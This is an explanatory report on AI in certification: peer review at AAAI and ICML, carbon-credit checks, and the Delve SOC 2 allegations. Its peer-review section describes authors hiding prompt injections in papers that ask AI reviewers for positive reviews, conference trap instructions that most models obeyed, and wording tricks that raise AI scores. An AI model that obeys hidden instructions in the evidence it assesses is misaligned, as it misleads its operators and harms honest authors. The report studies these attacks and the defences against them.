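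Grok's accuracy may depend partly on Community Notes, the system it competes with. Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou projected how Community Notes would have developed without Grok. In the three months after Grok's launch, requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below that projection, Indicator reports. A projection from three months of earlier data can't rule out other causes. Bobek and colleagues see Grok as a complement to notes, because the two mostly address different posts and a question to Grok doesn't predict whether a correction will follow. But if Zhou and Hou are right, Grok is drawing effort away from one of the few things known to correct it. In the airport case, Grok could cite a note only after volunteers had written and approved it.

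## Scientific papers: AI reviewers and hidden instructions

A journal or conference certifies a scientific paper by publishing it. In peer review, it asks several experts to read the paper and report its faults, and an editor or committee then decides whether to accept it. Suppose a paper claims that a new coating halves rust on steel footbridges. The reviewers rarely repeat the rust tests, so acceptance doesn't prove the claim. It shows only that experts looked for errors and found none serious enough to stop publication. Even so, the paper may lead an engineer to choose the coating, a funder to pay for a larger trial, or a university to hire the paper's author.

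Authors therefore have a lot to gain from acceptance, and they treat it as a prize. With a critic's exaggeration, the machine-learning blog post argmin's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* describes conference review as little more than a stamp for the author's CV, given to a random 20 to 25 per cent of over 33,000 submissions at one event. As with the station badge, false certification is the harder error to catch, since the engineer who bought a useless coating may not find out for years.

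Peer review is also short of reviewers. One large AI conference received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and nearly tripled its committee to over 28,000 people. Some reviewers use AI, often against the rules. According to TechRepublic's *AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Only Positive Comments*, about 19 per cent of researchers said they had used a language model somewhere in their reviewing. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that 21 per cent of the reviews at one conference in 2025 were probably AI-generated.

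### The AAAI-26 pilot

The conference with 30,000 submissions is run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society unrelated to the arbitration provider AAA. In autumn 2025 it gave an official AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review in its main track. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first use of AI reviews on every live submission at a major conference. The system produced all the reviews in less than a day for under $1 a paper, and OpenAI donated the computing credits.

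OpenAI's GPT-5 read each paper as a PDF and as a text version that preserved equations and tables, because in early tests it misread mathematics when given only the PDF. It then assessed, in five stages, whether the evidence supported the paper's main claims, whether the writing was clear, whether the experiments were adequate, whether the mathematics and algorithms were correct, and how much the paper added to earlier work. For the footbridge paper, it could run code to recalculate the rust rates in a table and search the web for earlier studies of coatings. Finally, it drafted a review, compared the draft with the paper and revised it.

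A second, smaller model screened the finished reviews for problems such as offensive language, bias and clues to the authors' identities, and the team inspected the reviews it flagged. This model never received the papers, so it could not check whether the reviews' criticisms were correct.

### Could the AI review affect acceptance?

The AI review contained no score or recommendation and did not replace any human reviewer. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) makes people solely responsible for decisions. The AI was therefore an adviser, the smallest role an organisation can give it.

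The AI review was advisory, but it could still affect which papers advanced. In the first phase, each paper had at least two human reviews as well as the AI review, and the senior committee members who chose which papers advanced could read them all. At the end of the second phase, they also received an AI summary of the reviews and discussion. Among committee members who answered a survey, 13.8 per cent said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6 per cent said it had not. Every paper received an AI review, so the pilot had no comparison group from which to calculate how many decisions would have been different without one. Withholding the AI review from a random half of the papers would have provided that comparison.

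Authors whose papers reached the second phase could reply to the AI review before a decision, as they would to a human one. The system did not revise its review in response, but the human reviewers could read the reply. The other authors saw the AI review when they learned that the committee had rejected their paper. If the AI had misread the rust table and a senior member had believed it, these authors would have found the mistake too late to save their submission.

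### How people rated the reviews

Biswas and colleagues collected 5,834 survey responses in which authors and committee members rated AI and human reviews on a scale from −2 to +2. AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria, with the largest leads in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). They did worse on the other three, as they overemphasised minor issues, contained more technical errors and gave slightly more wrong or unhelpful suggestions. Overall, 53.9 per cent of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2 per cent did not.

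Authors liked the AI reviews more than committee members did, perhaps partly because these reviews could not recommend rejection. The respondents were also volunteers, and authors returned only 575 questionnaires about AI reviews, for nearly 23,000 papers. The committee's answers were more balanced, with 46.6 per cent agreeing that the AI had found concerns a human would struggle to catch and 49.4 per cent agreeing that it had missed points a human would probably have caught.

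The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. Others said it misread some equations and tables, dwelt on trivial faults and wrote too much. It rarely invented sources. The team checked 1,356 citations in 100 of its reviews and found one mistake, a real paper attributed to the wrong venue. A system that searches for its sources and checks its draft can therefore largely avoid false authorities like the five in the annulled Quebec award.

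The team also tested the system on papers with known errors. A language model inserted 783 errors into copies of 120 papers from the previous year's conference, one error per copy, and another model judged whether each review had found the error. The full system caught 64 per cent, compared with 43 per cent when the model wrote a review from a single prompt. It caught 76 per cent of the errors in mathematics and algorithms but only 45 per cent of those affecting a paper's significance. The stage devoted to significance had caught 53 per cent of the latter, so the system dropped some of that stage's findings when it combined everything into one review.

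These detection rates are useful but incomplete, because no human reviewers took the same test and the score counts the planted errors a review found without penalizing faults it invented. A review with fifty objections could catch nearly every planted error and also give the committee dozens of bad reasons to reject the paper. The people who built the system also designed the survey and the test. One website that hosts the report by Biswas and colleagues labels it a preprint that "has not been certified by peer review".

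### Hidden text in preprints

Authors can hide instructions in a paper to sway reviewers who secretly paste it into a chatbot, and the AAAI pilot's designers had to guard against this too. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported that 17 preprints (manuscripts posted online before peer review) contained hidden text telling AI tools to review the paper favourably. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea and Columbia University in the United States, and most of the papers were in computer science. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) counted 18 such papers. Some contained a simple command, and others a detailed framework for the evaluation.

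A KAIST professor who co-wrote one of the papers called the hidden text inappropriate and said the authors would withdraw the paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). KAIST said it had not known about the practice and would draw up guidelines on AI. According to *AI Manipulation of the Peer Review Process*, in the newsletter Radiology AI, other authors withdrew papers, some apologised, and several institutions opened investigations. Prestigious conferences had already accepted some of the papers.

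A Waseda professor defended the hidden text as a check on "lazy reviewers" who break the rules by using AI. The complaint about such reviewers is fair. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025) describes an author who received an AI-written review recommending rejection, although two other reviewers leaned towards acceptance. The editors did not replace the reviewer, and the author later hid instructions in a paper. But hidden text meant to catch lazy reviewers only needs to make the AI leave a harmless marker in the review. These were instructions to praise the paper, which would help a bad paper as much as a good one, and *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts* rejects the defence for that reason.

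ICML's organisers took the same view. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), they classed hidden requests for a favourable review as misconduct, even though the conference banned reviewers from using AI to write reviews. They compared such a request to offering a bribe, which is wrong even if the reviewer must refuse it. They accepted hidden text meant only to detect AI use.

The true number of papers with hidden requests is probably higher, because authors can remove the text after review. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026), for example, reports that Nick Brown, who investigates suspect research, found an instruction to AI reviewers in a preprint, but the journal version did not contain it. Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) reports that the publisher Taylor & Francis retracted a biomechanics paper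 that had been published with a hidden instruction, after its authors confirmed that they had inserted it. The publisher punished the attempt, but the retraction doesn't establish that a reviewer used AI or that the instruction changed a verdict.

### Why a model may obey the evidence

A language model receives the operator's instructions and the author's paper as one stream of text. The operator can mark where the paper begins, and developers train models to give the operator's instructions priority, but the model still has to work out from the text itself which sentences are instructions to follow. A clerk who found the note "approve this" in a landlord's application would realize that the landlord had put it there to get approval, but a model may follow it as part of the job. Security researchers call planting such instructions prompt injection.

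A document file can also contain text that is invisible to a person reading the page. In *prompt injection*, a collection of articles on the website Techdirt, Masnick and Moody report a warning about this from the Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel. A tool that summarises a legal brief reads everything in the file, so one party could give it directions that the judge never sees. In August 2026, the site reported on a plaintiff without a lawyer who had hidden instructions in court filings and, when caught, hid more. In tests by lawyers, some models flagged the hidden text, but others did not. Schneier (2025) notes in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers* that job applicants had already used the method on software that sorts CVs.

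An operator can look for hidden instructions by comparing the text in the file with the text a person can see on the page. AAAI said its system had safeguards to detect them and that it had tested these safeguards against known attacks, but its FAQ gives no detection rates.

### The conferences' own traps

The organisers of ICML 2026 put hidden instructions in the papers under review and measured how often models obeyed them. One group of reviewers could use language models for limited help, and another had agreed not to use them at all. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that every paper contained a hidden instruction to include two particular phrases in the review. The organisers drew each paper's phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any given pair was below one in ten billion. A reviewer who wrote both phrases had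 almost certainly copied text from a model.

In tests before the submission deadline, most of the models followed the instruction more than 80 per cent of the time. The trap then caught 795 reviews, about 1 per cent of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. After someone had checked every case by hand, the organisers deleted the reviews. They also rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of these reviewers, who had to review in order to submit their own work. The real number of violations must be higher, because the trap was publicly known for almost the whole review period and was easy to avoid.

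The 80 per cent figure measures obedience to hidden text, not how far such text can raise a score. Adding two odd phrases does not conflict with reviewing a paper, so a model that adds them might still resist an order to praise a weak one. But most of these models did act on the hidden text, so an operator cannot assume that a model will ignore instructions in the evidence.

The traps can also harm innocent authors. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) hid similar instructions in papers it sent to reviewers in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Sören Auer found one in a paper, assumed its authors had put it there and rejected the paper. He reversed his decision after finding the same thing in a second paper. Auer suspects that other reviewers made the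 same mistake and didn't correct it. The organisers say that when reviewers ask, they tell them not to penalise the authors, but reviewers who don't ask may still penalise them.

### Higher scores without hidden text

Authors can also influence an AI reviewer through visible wording. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, tested abstracts that were reworded without changing their scientific content. On a 10-point scale, the strongest method raised the average acceptance rating by 1.31 points when Gemini 3 Flash was the reviewer and by 0.88 when GPT 5.4 Mini was. It succeeded about 38 per cent of the time, and more than half the time if the first AI review had suggested rejection. Part of that increase may be chance, because a paper with an unusually harsh first review would tend to do better on a second reading anyway.

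The new abstracts also raised the models' ratings of the papers' soundness, although the research was unchanged. The method took about five minutes and $1 for a ten-page paper, and the author did not need to know which model would review the paper. A filter for hidden text would not detect the changes, and a ban would be hard to enforce because they look like ordinary editing.

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports similar gains from automatically rewriting whole papers, which it calls "paper laundering", for about $0.25 each. It also found that AI scores correlated weakly with human scores (0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement) but more strongly with each other (0.49). If AI reviewers share preferences that human reviewers don't, wording that raises one model's score will often raise another's, which would help explain why Gal's method worked without knowledge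 of the reviewer.

The same study compared how well human and AI scores predicted acceptance for 8,015 papers. Given a random accepted paper and a random rejected one, the average human score would rank the accepted paper higher about 82 per cent of the time, and the average AI score 71 per cent. That comparison favours people, because committees use the human scores when they decide. A fairer test would be how well the scores predicted whether later researchers could reproduce the results, but that takes years to establish.

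### Testing the evidence on a copy of the judge

Whoever makes a claim usually also writes much of the evidence that an AI judge assesses. This was already true with human reviewers, whom authors have always tried to please. But an author who submits to a human committee gets one attempt and waits months for the answer. With an AI reviewer, an author could produce 20 versions of the footbridge paper for $5, have them all reviewed for less than $20, and submit the version that scored best. People who plant false sources to sway a market settlement can rehearse in the same way, but they first have to get something published, while an author only has to upload a file.

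AAAI tried to prevent this by not letting authors test their papers on the system beforehand, and Biswas and colleagues withheld the exact prompts. But the report by Biswas and colleagues describes each stage of the review, and anyone could pay to use GPT-5, so an author could build a rough copy of the system. Gal's results suggest that even a rough copy might be unnecessary. As in a prediction market, secret prompts make rehearsal harder but reduce transparency. Leaving out the score was probably the better protection, because it gave authors no number to inflate and left the committee to weigh the arguments.

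If a conference relied on AI scores, honest authors would suffer as well as readers. Places are limited, so each weak paper that gained a place through better wording would push out another that deserved it. Honest authors would have to copy the method to keep up. Once everyone had done so, nobody would have an advantage, and the scores would be a less accurate measure of the research than before.

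The operator can rehearse too, by rewording each abstract several times and sending a paper to a person if the score changes sharply. This would cost a few dollars at Gal's prices and would reveal a judge that responds to style, but it would not catch false data that stayed the same in every version. For that, the conference would need evidence from someone other than the authors, such as a rust test by an independent laboratory. Such a test would cost far more than the AI review, and conferences already struggle to find enough people to read the papers.

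## Carbon projects: AI checks before credits are issued

Carbon markets pay for a kind of outside check that scientific conferences can rarely afford. A carbon credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or an equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas, that a project has removed from the atmosphere or kept out of it. Companies buy credits to offset their own emissions. In the voluntary market, they do this by choice, and private organisations certify the projects. Buyers have to rely on the certificate because they cannot inspect emissions that were avoided.

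### How a project earns credits

*Offsetting Accountability* (Ostfeld, 2025), a report for the anti-corruption group Transparency International U.S., describes how carbon credits are usually issued and used. A developer designs a project under a published methodology, which sets the rules for calculating credits for that type of project. The design includes a baseline, a forecast of what would happen without money from credits. An outside auditor, formally a validation and verification body, checks the design against the rules. Once the project is running, the developer reports its results, and the same or another auditor checks the report. A registry then issues the credits. A company that counts a credit against its emissions "retires" it, so that nobody can use it again.

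Verra, a non-profit in Washington, DC, is the largest registry. Projects it certified supplied 64 per cent of all credits retired in 2024.

### Who pays, and where the time goes

Developers of Verra projects choose and pay their own auditors. Developers also pay Verra a fee for every credit it issues, and these fees made up nearly 80 per cent of its revenue in 2023. Auditors pay Verra an annual fee, which Verra's *Validation and Verification* lists among the conditions for working on its projects. Developers, auditors and Verra therefore all have a financial interest in projects passing.

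The legal scholars Coglianese and Giles examined 95 Verra projects that had greatly overstated their credits. Of the 33 auditors active in December 2024, 21 had validated at least one of these projects. Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025) reports this as a sign of systematic flaws. Carbon Pulse's *Auditor group rebuts study alleging systemic bias in carbon offset verifications* (2025) reports that the auditors' trade body rejected the study's claims. The problem clearly extends beyond a few firms, but the study examined only projects already known to be flawed, so it cannot show how often auditors make mistakes. Verra's *Beyond the Headlines* replies that its staff review every audit, frequently find problems, and resolve them before issuing credits.

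Isometric, a British registry, charges buyers rather than developers. Its fee is flat, regardless of how many credits it issues, and it chooses and pays the auditors itself, according to its standard. May (2025), in *Pricing at Isometric*, presents this as a way to remove bad incentives. It stops developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. But buyers are not always strict either, because a buyer that only wants to report lower emissions can use a false credit as easily as a true one until somebody exposes it.

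Isometric says certification can take 12 months or more. Auditors have to read the files, developers have to supply missing evidence, and the registry has its own queue. Verra (2026) claims that it cut its review times by 30 to 70 per cent in 2025, depending on the type of review. It also lets developers pay to enter a priority queue.

### AI checks at Isometric and Regen Network

In *AI-assisted validation in Certify*, Sitarska (2025) announced Isometric's first AI check in September. The system compares a developer's project design with the relevant methodology and flags missing evidence or unmet requirements. The developer fixes the gaps, and the system checks again. An auditor then opens the file, along with a record of the problems raised and resolved. At launch, only some auditors could use the feature.

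Isometric has since made much larger claims. Jubbawy (2026), in *Isometric raises $40M to bring agentic certification to the industrial economy*, writes that the company's AI agents cross-check all the data behind a claim, including sensor readings and satellite images, and do in hours what used to take months. According to Isometric's website, the agents also suggest solutions to auditors during the review. Auditors could end up approving conclusions prepared for them, as critics allege happened with some security certificates.

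Regen Network, a registry for carbon and biodiversity credits, has built a similar tool for its staff. According to Anderson's *The Registry Assistant*, a typical review takes six to eight hours, much of it spent comparing dates and names across dozens of PDFs. One soil-carbon methodology has 23 requirements. The assistant sorts the documents, matches them to the requirements and extracts the relevant passages with page numbers. It then checks, for example, whether the land title and the project plan name the same owner. A reviewer has several chances to catch and correct mistakes before making the final decision.

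Anderson gives a 50 to 70 per cent reduction in review time as a target, not a result. A Czech and Slovak partnership wants to register 111 farms, which would take 666 to 888 hours to review at the current pace. Meeting the target would cut that to between 200 and 444 hours, but would save at most 5.6 hours on any one project. Faster reviews would noticeably shorten a year-long certification only if projects spend much of the year waiting for a reviewer.

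No outside test supports these figures, and the announcements do not report how many faults the AI misses or how many it flags wrongly. *AI could double carbon project audit speed* (Carbon Pulse, 2025) reports an executive's estimate that AI could cut audit times by up to half, but this too is only about speed. The nearest public measure of accuracy is Verra's success rates for human auditors in project reviews closed during 2025. These rates show how an auditor's work fared with Verra's staff, but not whether the climate benefited. Isometric or Regen could run its AI on the files of the 95 overstated projects, mixed with files from projects whose claims have held up, and publish how many it flagged in each group.

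The early checks also let developers rehearse their submissions, as AI reviewers let authors do. When a check flags a missing laboratory report, an honest developer can upload it, but a dishonest one now knows which report to forge. Isometric's record of resolved problems could help auditors catch forgeries, because they might look harder at a land title that appeared the day after the AI flagged it as missing.

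### Verra's digital solar audit

In Verra's pilot on the island of Grande Comore, in the Comoros, the auditor SustainCERT used its own platform to collect electricity readings directly at two solar parks (SustainCERT, 2026). Algorithms checked the readings for gaps and anomalies, the developer addressed them, and the platform sent the verified results to Verra electronically. Because nobody has to assemble a yearly file by hand, Verra can issue credits every month or two.

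SustainCERT's account does not mention a language model or any AI judgement. An anomaly check can be as simple as a rule that flags solar power generated at midnight. SustainCERT's *From pilot to practice* (2026) also stresses that the system does not replace human oversight. Verra releases 80 per cent of the approved credits and withholds the rest until a full verification after a year. That verification also covers matters such as consultation with local people.

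SustainCERT (2026) now sells this service to other renewable energy projects. It covers the steps from collecting the data to generating the monitoring report, which developers normally write and auditors check. SustainCERT is an accredited, independent auditor, but if its software mishandles the readings, it will have to find the mistake in its own work.

### Are the documents complete and consistent?

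A certifier has to establish that the documents are in order, that the claimed emissions reduction is the right size, and that the reduction would not have happened without the project. The solar project shows how far AI could help with each of these.

AI is best suited to checking the documents. *Verra’s First DMRV Solar Project Pushes Carbon Credits into the Digital Era*, an article on a carbon news site, describes two solar parks of 4 megawatts each. It gives their combined total as 10,080 panels of 405 watts, which comes to 4.08 megawatts, enough for only one park. It also gives each park's annual output as 12.7 gigawatt-hours, which would require a 4-megawatt park to run at full power for 8.7 hours every day. Each park probably has 10,080 panels, and the two together probably generate 12.7 gigawatt-hours a year. The project's own file may not contain these errors, but an AI system could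 find similar ones across hundreds of pages in minutes.

Badgley and Chay (2026) criticise contradictions in the paperwork of Chinese projects that earn credits by capturing methane from pig manure (*Offset project paperwork should be internally consistent. It's not*). This industry involves about a tenth of China's pigs.

A project file can also be consistent but misleading. Ostfeld describes 37 Chinese rice projects that Verra later revoked. Verra's methodology accepted only small projects, so developers had split large operations into dozens of nearly identical ones just under the size limit. An AI system that checked each file separately could have passed them all, but one that compared files would probably have detected the repetition. However, someone had to visit the fields to conduct the interviews, which suggested that farmers did not know about the projects.

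### Is the measured quantity right?

A solar park's emissions savings are the electricity it supplies multiplied by the emissions each unit is supposed to avoid. The news article reports savings of 9,384 tonnes a year. If the two parks together generate 12,700 megawatt-hours a year, the savings are 0.74 tonnes per megawatt-hour. The parks would earn about 782 credits in an average month, of which Verra would release 626 and withhold 156.

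Software can compare the meter readings with the weather and the size of the parks to detect a faulty meter or a month counted twice. The 0.74 is harder to check because it depends on which power stations the solar parks replace. *General Equilibrium Effects of Carbon Offsets* (2026) explains that such calculations assume clean electricity displaces an equal amount of dirty electricity. On Grande Comore, the diesel plants had been unreliable and fewer than 60 per cent of people had electricity. If a tenth of the solar power met demand that the diesel plants had never served, the island would save a tenth less diesel, but the meter readings would be the same.

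Certifiers need to know where trees are before they can estimate how much carbon they store. *A Global Dataset of Location Data Integrity-Assessed Reforestation Efforts* (John, Allotey and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,289,068 planting sites from 45,628 projects, not all of which sell credits. Fifteen per cent of the projects had no location data that a computer could read. Among sites with a mapped boundary, 79 per cent failed at least one of ten tests. For example, some boundaries enclosed roads or overlapped with other sites. Others were nearly perfect circles, which suggests that somebody had drawn a ring around a point on the map.

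Failing one test is weak evidence of a bad boundary. John and colleagues compared 250 boundaries with satellite images by eye and found that 225 matched the planted area. All 250 had failed at least one test, so nine out of ten of these warnings were false alarms by that measure. Sites that failed more tests were worse:

| Tests failed | Sites checked | Boundary wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One | 114 | 5 |
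| Two or three | 128 | 13 |
| Four or more | 8 | 7 |

If a registry escalated only sites with four or more failures, people would review 8 sites and catch 7 of the 25 bad boundaries. Lowering the threshold to two failures would catch 20, but people would have to review 136 sites.

Satellite records are also imperfect evidence. One widely used dataset misses about half of real tree-cover gains in the tropics, so an AI judge that relied on it alone could wrongly reject a successful planting. Language models can help fill gaps by extracting details from project descriptions. Two small, older models found the right species in 264 of 305 documents and the right planting dates in 278. But the models could only extract what the developer had written, and some "reforestation" sites were already dense forest when planting supposedly began.

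### Would it have happened anyway?

Additionality means that the reduction would not have happened without the project and the money from its credits. If the solar parks on Grande Comore would have been built anyway, all 9,384 credits a year are false certifications, even if every meter reading is correct. The electricity data don't show whether the parks needed the money from credits. Imported diesel is expensive, so solar power might have paid for itself, but an island with an unreliable grid may struggle to attract investors.

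*General Equilibrium Effects of Carbon Offsets* cites a review that found two common tests for additionality. In barrier analysis, the developer identifies an obstacle, such as a lack of finance, that would have stopped the project. In investment analysis, the developer shows that the project would not be profitable enough without credits.

A small change in a forecast can change the result of an investment analysis. Suppose a solar park costs $10 million, investors want a yearly return of 10 per cent, and the developer expects to earn $950,000 a year from electricity. The return is 9.5 per cent, too low to attract them. Selling 9,384 credits a year at $10 each raises it to 10.4 per cent, so the project appears additional. But if the developer could really expect $1 million a year from electricity, about 5 per cent more, the park would return 10 per cent without credits and fail the test.

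An AI system can check this arithmetic, compare the forecast with market prices and search for similar parks built without credits. These checks would make a weak claim harder to defend, but the result would still be an estimate of something nobody can observe. Human auditors face the same limit. According to Energy Connects' *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets*, they have to assess the credibility of judgements and assumptions. A checklist tool is particularly risky because it may mark the requirement as met when it finds an investment analysis in the file, and a busy reviewer may then assume that somebody has tested the claim.

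Comparing a site with similar places gives better evidence than the project file alone. John and colleagues found that planted sites grew greener over time, but so did the land within 500 metres of them. Trees may have spread past the boundary, or the whole area may have been recovering anyway.

Compliance with a methodology can make an inflated baseline look sound. The developer of the Kariba forest project in Zimbabwe first estimated that the project would generate about 52 million credits. The estimate rose to nearly 200 million under a Verra-approved methodology, and Verra's rules did not require a new baseline for ten years. An AI system that checked the calculation against the methodology could have confirmed the higher number.

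### Who is liable for a bad project?

Suppose an AI check passes a reforestation project with no trees, an auditor signs the report, the registry issues 100,000 credits and an airline retires them. The auditor is the obvious party to hold responsible. Open Carbon Protocol's *Working as a VVB on the OCP* requires auditors to be legal organisations with professional indemnity insurance, partly so that they can be held liable. An AI system cannot meet that requirement, so under such rules a firm has to take responsibility for the verdict.

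The firm's duty may be narrow, however. Ostfeld reports that Verra's programme guide makes auditors responsible for compliance with procedure, not for whether a project benefits the climate. An auditor who followed every step and relied on the registry's AI could argue that it had done its job. That argument would be stronger at Isometric, which supplies the AI and also chooses and pays the auditor. Anderson says final accountability at Regen stays with people, but does not say who would pay for a mistake.

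Earlier failures suggest that much of the loss may go uncompensated. After the rice projects collapsed, Verra suspended four auditors from certifying agriculture and forestry projects and ordered compensation. The oil company Shell, which had represented at least nine of the projects and used nearly two million of the credits, ended its agreement with the Chinese developer and faced no consequences, according to Ostfeld. In the Kariba case, Verra asked for compensation for 15 million excess credits in September 2025 but left retired credits unchanged.

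The airline may therefore keep its claim to have offset its emissions, and has little reason to sue anyone unless the false credits embarrass it. The people harmed by the extra emissions have no contract with the developer, the auditor or the registry. A registry could partly fix this by promising to replace, at its own expense, any credit that its AI should have stopped. Isometric does not promise this in its announcements of its AI checks.

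## Security certificates: the allegations against Delve

Buyers of software, like buyers of carbon credits, pay for something they cannot inspect. Suppose a start-up stores tenants' bank statements for letting agencies. An agency can't examine the start-up's servers or its employees' laptops, so it asks for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. In this report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on whether the start-up's security measures, known as controls, exist and work as claimed. People often call the report a certificate, and the accounting firm acts as the certifier.

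Delve, a San Francisco start-up, sold AI-assisted preparation for these reports. In March 2026, an anonymous group of customers accused the company of inventing evidence and writing the auditors' conclusions itself. Delve denies this. No prosecutor appears to have announced charges, and no court appears to have ruled on the allegations.

### What a SOC 2 report contains

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards for SOC 2 reports, and only licensed CPA firms may issue them. No law requires a company to have a report, but many large customers won't buy from a company without one. A Type I report covers the design of a company's controls on a given date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, which was three months for Delve's clients.

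The start-up writes a description of its systems and signs a statement that the description is accurate. The auditor then designs and runs tests, and writes the results and the overall opinion. If the start-up claims to encrypt all 80 of its laptops, for example, the auditor might pick 20 and check their settings. If three are unencrypted, the auditor should include that in the report, and the agency can decide whether it matters.

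### Why the auditor must be independent

The start-up chooses and pays the auditor, as the developers of most carbon projects do, so professional rules have to protect the auditor's independence. New York law, quoted by the New York State Education Department (2026), requires independence for every "attest" service, which covers audits and similar work by licensed accountants. The AICPA's standards also bar the auditor from making management decisions for the client.

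These rules exist because whoever prepares the evidence has already decided that it is good enough. If the same firm also writes the conclusion, nobody checks for problems the evidence misses, such as an unencrypted laptop.

Wisnieski (2026), in *SOC 2 Isn’t A Software Feature, It’s An Independent Attestation*, accepts that software can collect evidence and match it to controls, but argues that only an independent accountant can judge that evidence and give the opinion. He writes for an audit firm that would lose work if software took over, but his distinction follows from the purpose of a SOC 2 report.

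A compliance platform can weaken an auditor's independence even if it plays no part in writing the audit's conclusion. If the platform refers hundreds of clients to one small audit firm, that firm has a reason not to fail them.

### The leaked reports

In December 2025, hundreds of Delve's clients received an anonymous email saying that Delve had left a spreadsheet of confidential audit reports open to the public, and that the reports were fraudulent. According to Sherry's *The Delve Scandal*, in the business magazine Inc., an account named DeepDelver published a long article about the reports on 18 March 2026. The writer claimed to work for a Delve client and to have investigated with others.

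According to *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), the leaked files included 494 SOC 2 reports. One sentence about security software on laptops and other devices appeared in 493 of them, as did a vague sentence about cloud infrastructure. An ungrammatical sentence about security policies appeared in 492. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, summarised the claim as 493 nearly identical reports. The searches don't establish that, because shared sentences show that the reports used a common template but not how much of the remaining text was the same. DeepDelver says only the client's signature, a short description of the company and two diagrams differed.

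The test results are harder to explain as standard wording. All 259 Type II reports stated that the auditor could not test the same four controls, because no security incident had occurred, no key employee had changed role, no customer had left, and no cyber incident had triggered the client's insurance. If each client had a 99 per cent chance of keeping every customer for three months, the chance that all 259 did so would be about 7 per cent. At 95 per cent, it would be about two in a million. The insurance result also makes no sense, because an auditor can check whether a company is insured by reading the policy, even if there has been no incident.

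Some drafts lacked the client's signature, system description and diagram but already contained the auditor's tests, results and favourable opinion. An auditor who has no description of a system cannot have tested it, so these passages were either placeholders or fabrications. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) adds the allegation that conclusions were written before the observation periods ended.

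Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, described the leaked files as drafts, and an auditor could have replaced every prewritten result before signing. DeepDelver alleges that auditors signed the drafts without checking them, and that the drafts already carried the licence number of one audit firm, Accorp. According to Development Corporate, a business blog, Accorp has denied any affiliation with Delve. An investigator could test both accounts by comparing the drafts with the signed reports and asking the auditors for their working papers.

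### Evidence for controls that did not exist

DeepDelver's other allegations come mainly from its writer's experience as a client. Delve's platform supplied ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, a list of ten standard risks and three simulated security incidents, all of which a client could accept with a click. When the client had not put some employees through the required steps in time, Delve allegedly marked their training, background checks and laptop security as complete.

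The platform also offered a "trust page", a public web page listing a company's security measures. DeepDelver says its company's page was full before anyone had done any work. It listed a penetration test, in which experts try to break into a system, and a data recovery rehearsal, but the company had done neither.

The writer admits that the company adopted policies it knew were false and kept quiet when those policies helped it win customers. This admission gives the account some credibility, because people rarely invent stories that make them look bad. But the writer is anonymous, so nobody can question them about what the screenshots leave out.

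### Delve's reply

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims*, published on 20 March according to the compliance blogger jcmunera, answers the main allegations one by one.

| Subject | DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | Delve writes the tests and conclusions | Delve issues no reports; licensed auditors test the controls independently and issue them |
| Auditors | Indian firms behind US shell companies sign without checking | Customers can choose their own auditor or one from a network of accredited firms that other platforms also use |
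| Repeated text | The reports come from Delve's template | Standard controls lead to similar wording, and auditors provide the templates |
| Evidence | Delve supplies fake minutes and forms | These are templates that customers must review, change and finalise |
| Automation | Clients mostly fill in forms and upload screenshots | The platform supports more than 120 automated integrations |

Delve also says in its reply that auditors get access to the evidence, customers get a draft report to edit, and "next" the auditors test the controls. By Delve's own account, a draft exists before the testing. Delve does not specify whether the draft customers received contained only the client's description and a list of controls, which would be ordinary preparation, or already contained results, which would match the allegation.

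Delve went further in a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, in which Kaushik wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Kaushik said it was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards, halting any automation that interacted with audit workflows, and offering customers free re-audits and penetration tests. Delve acknowledged problems with some auditors in its network and that its automation had played some part in audits, but it did not admit to writing conclusions or faking evidence.

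Kaushik also confirmed that the spreadsheet was Delve's. He alleged that an attacker had bought the product under false pretences, copied internal data and used it in a smear campaign with fabricated claims and selective screenshots. In a December email to clients, which DeepDelver reproduces, he had blamed human error for making the document public. Both explanations could be true, since someone can copy a file that a company has left open by mistake. Even if a hostile source chose the worst examples, that would not explain why all 259 Type II reports gave the same result for insurance.

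In a separate announcement, Delve promised that it would now message auditors in channels the customer could see, and that customers could ask for an engagement letter from the auditor. These changes are useful, but they also suggest that some customers had little direct contact with the firm that was supposed to be examining them.

### What investors and accounting bodies have done

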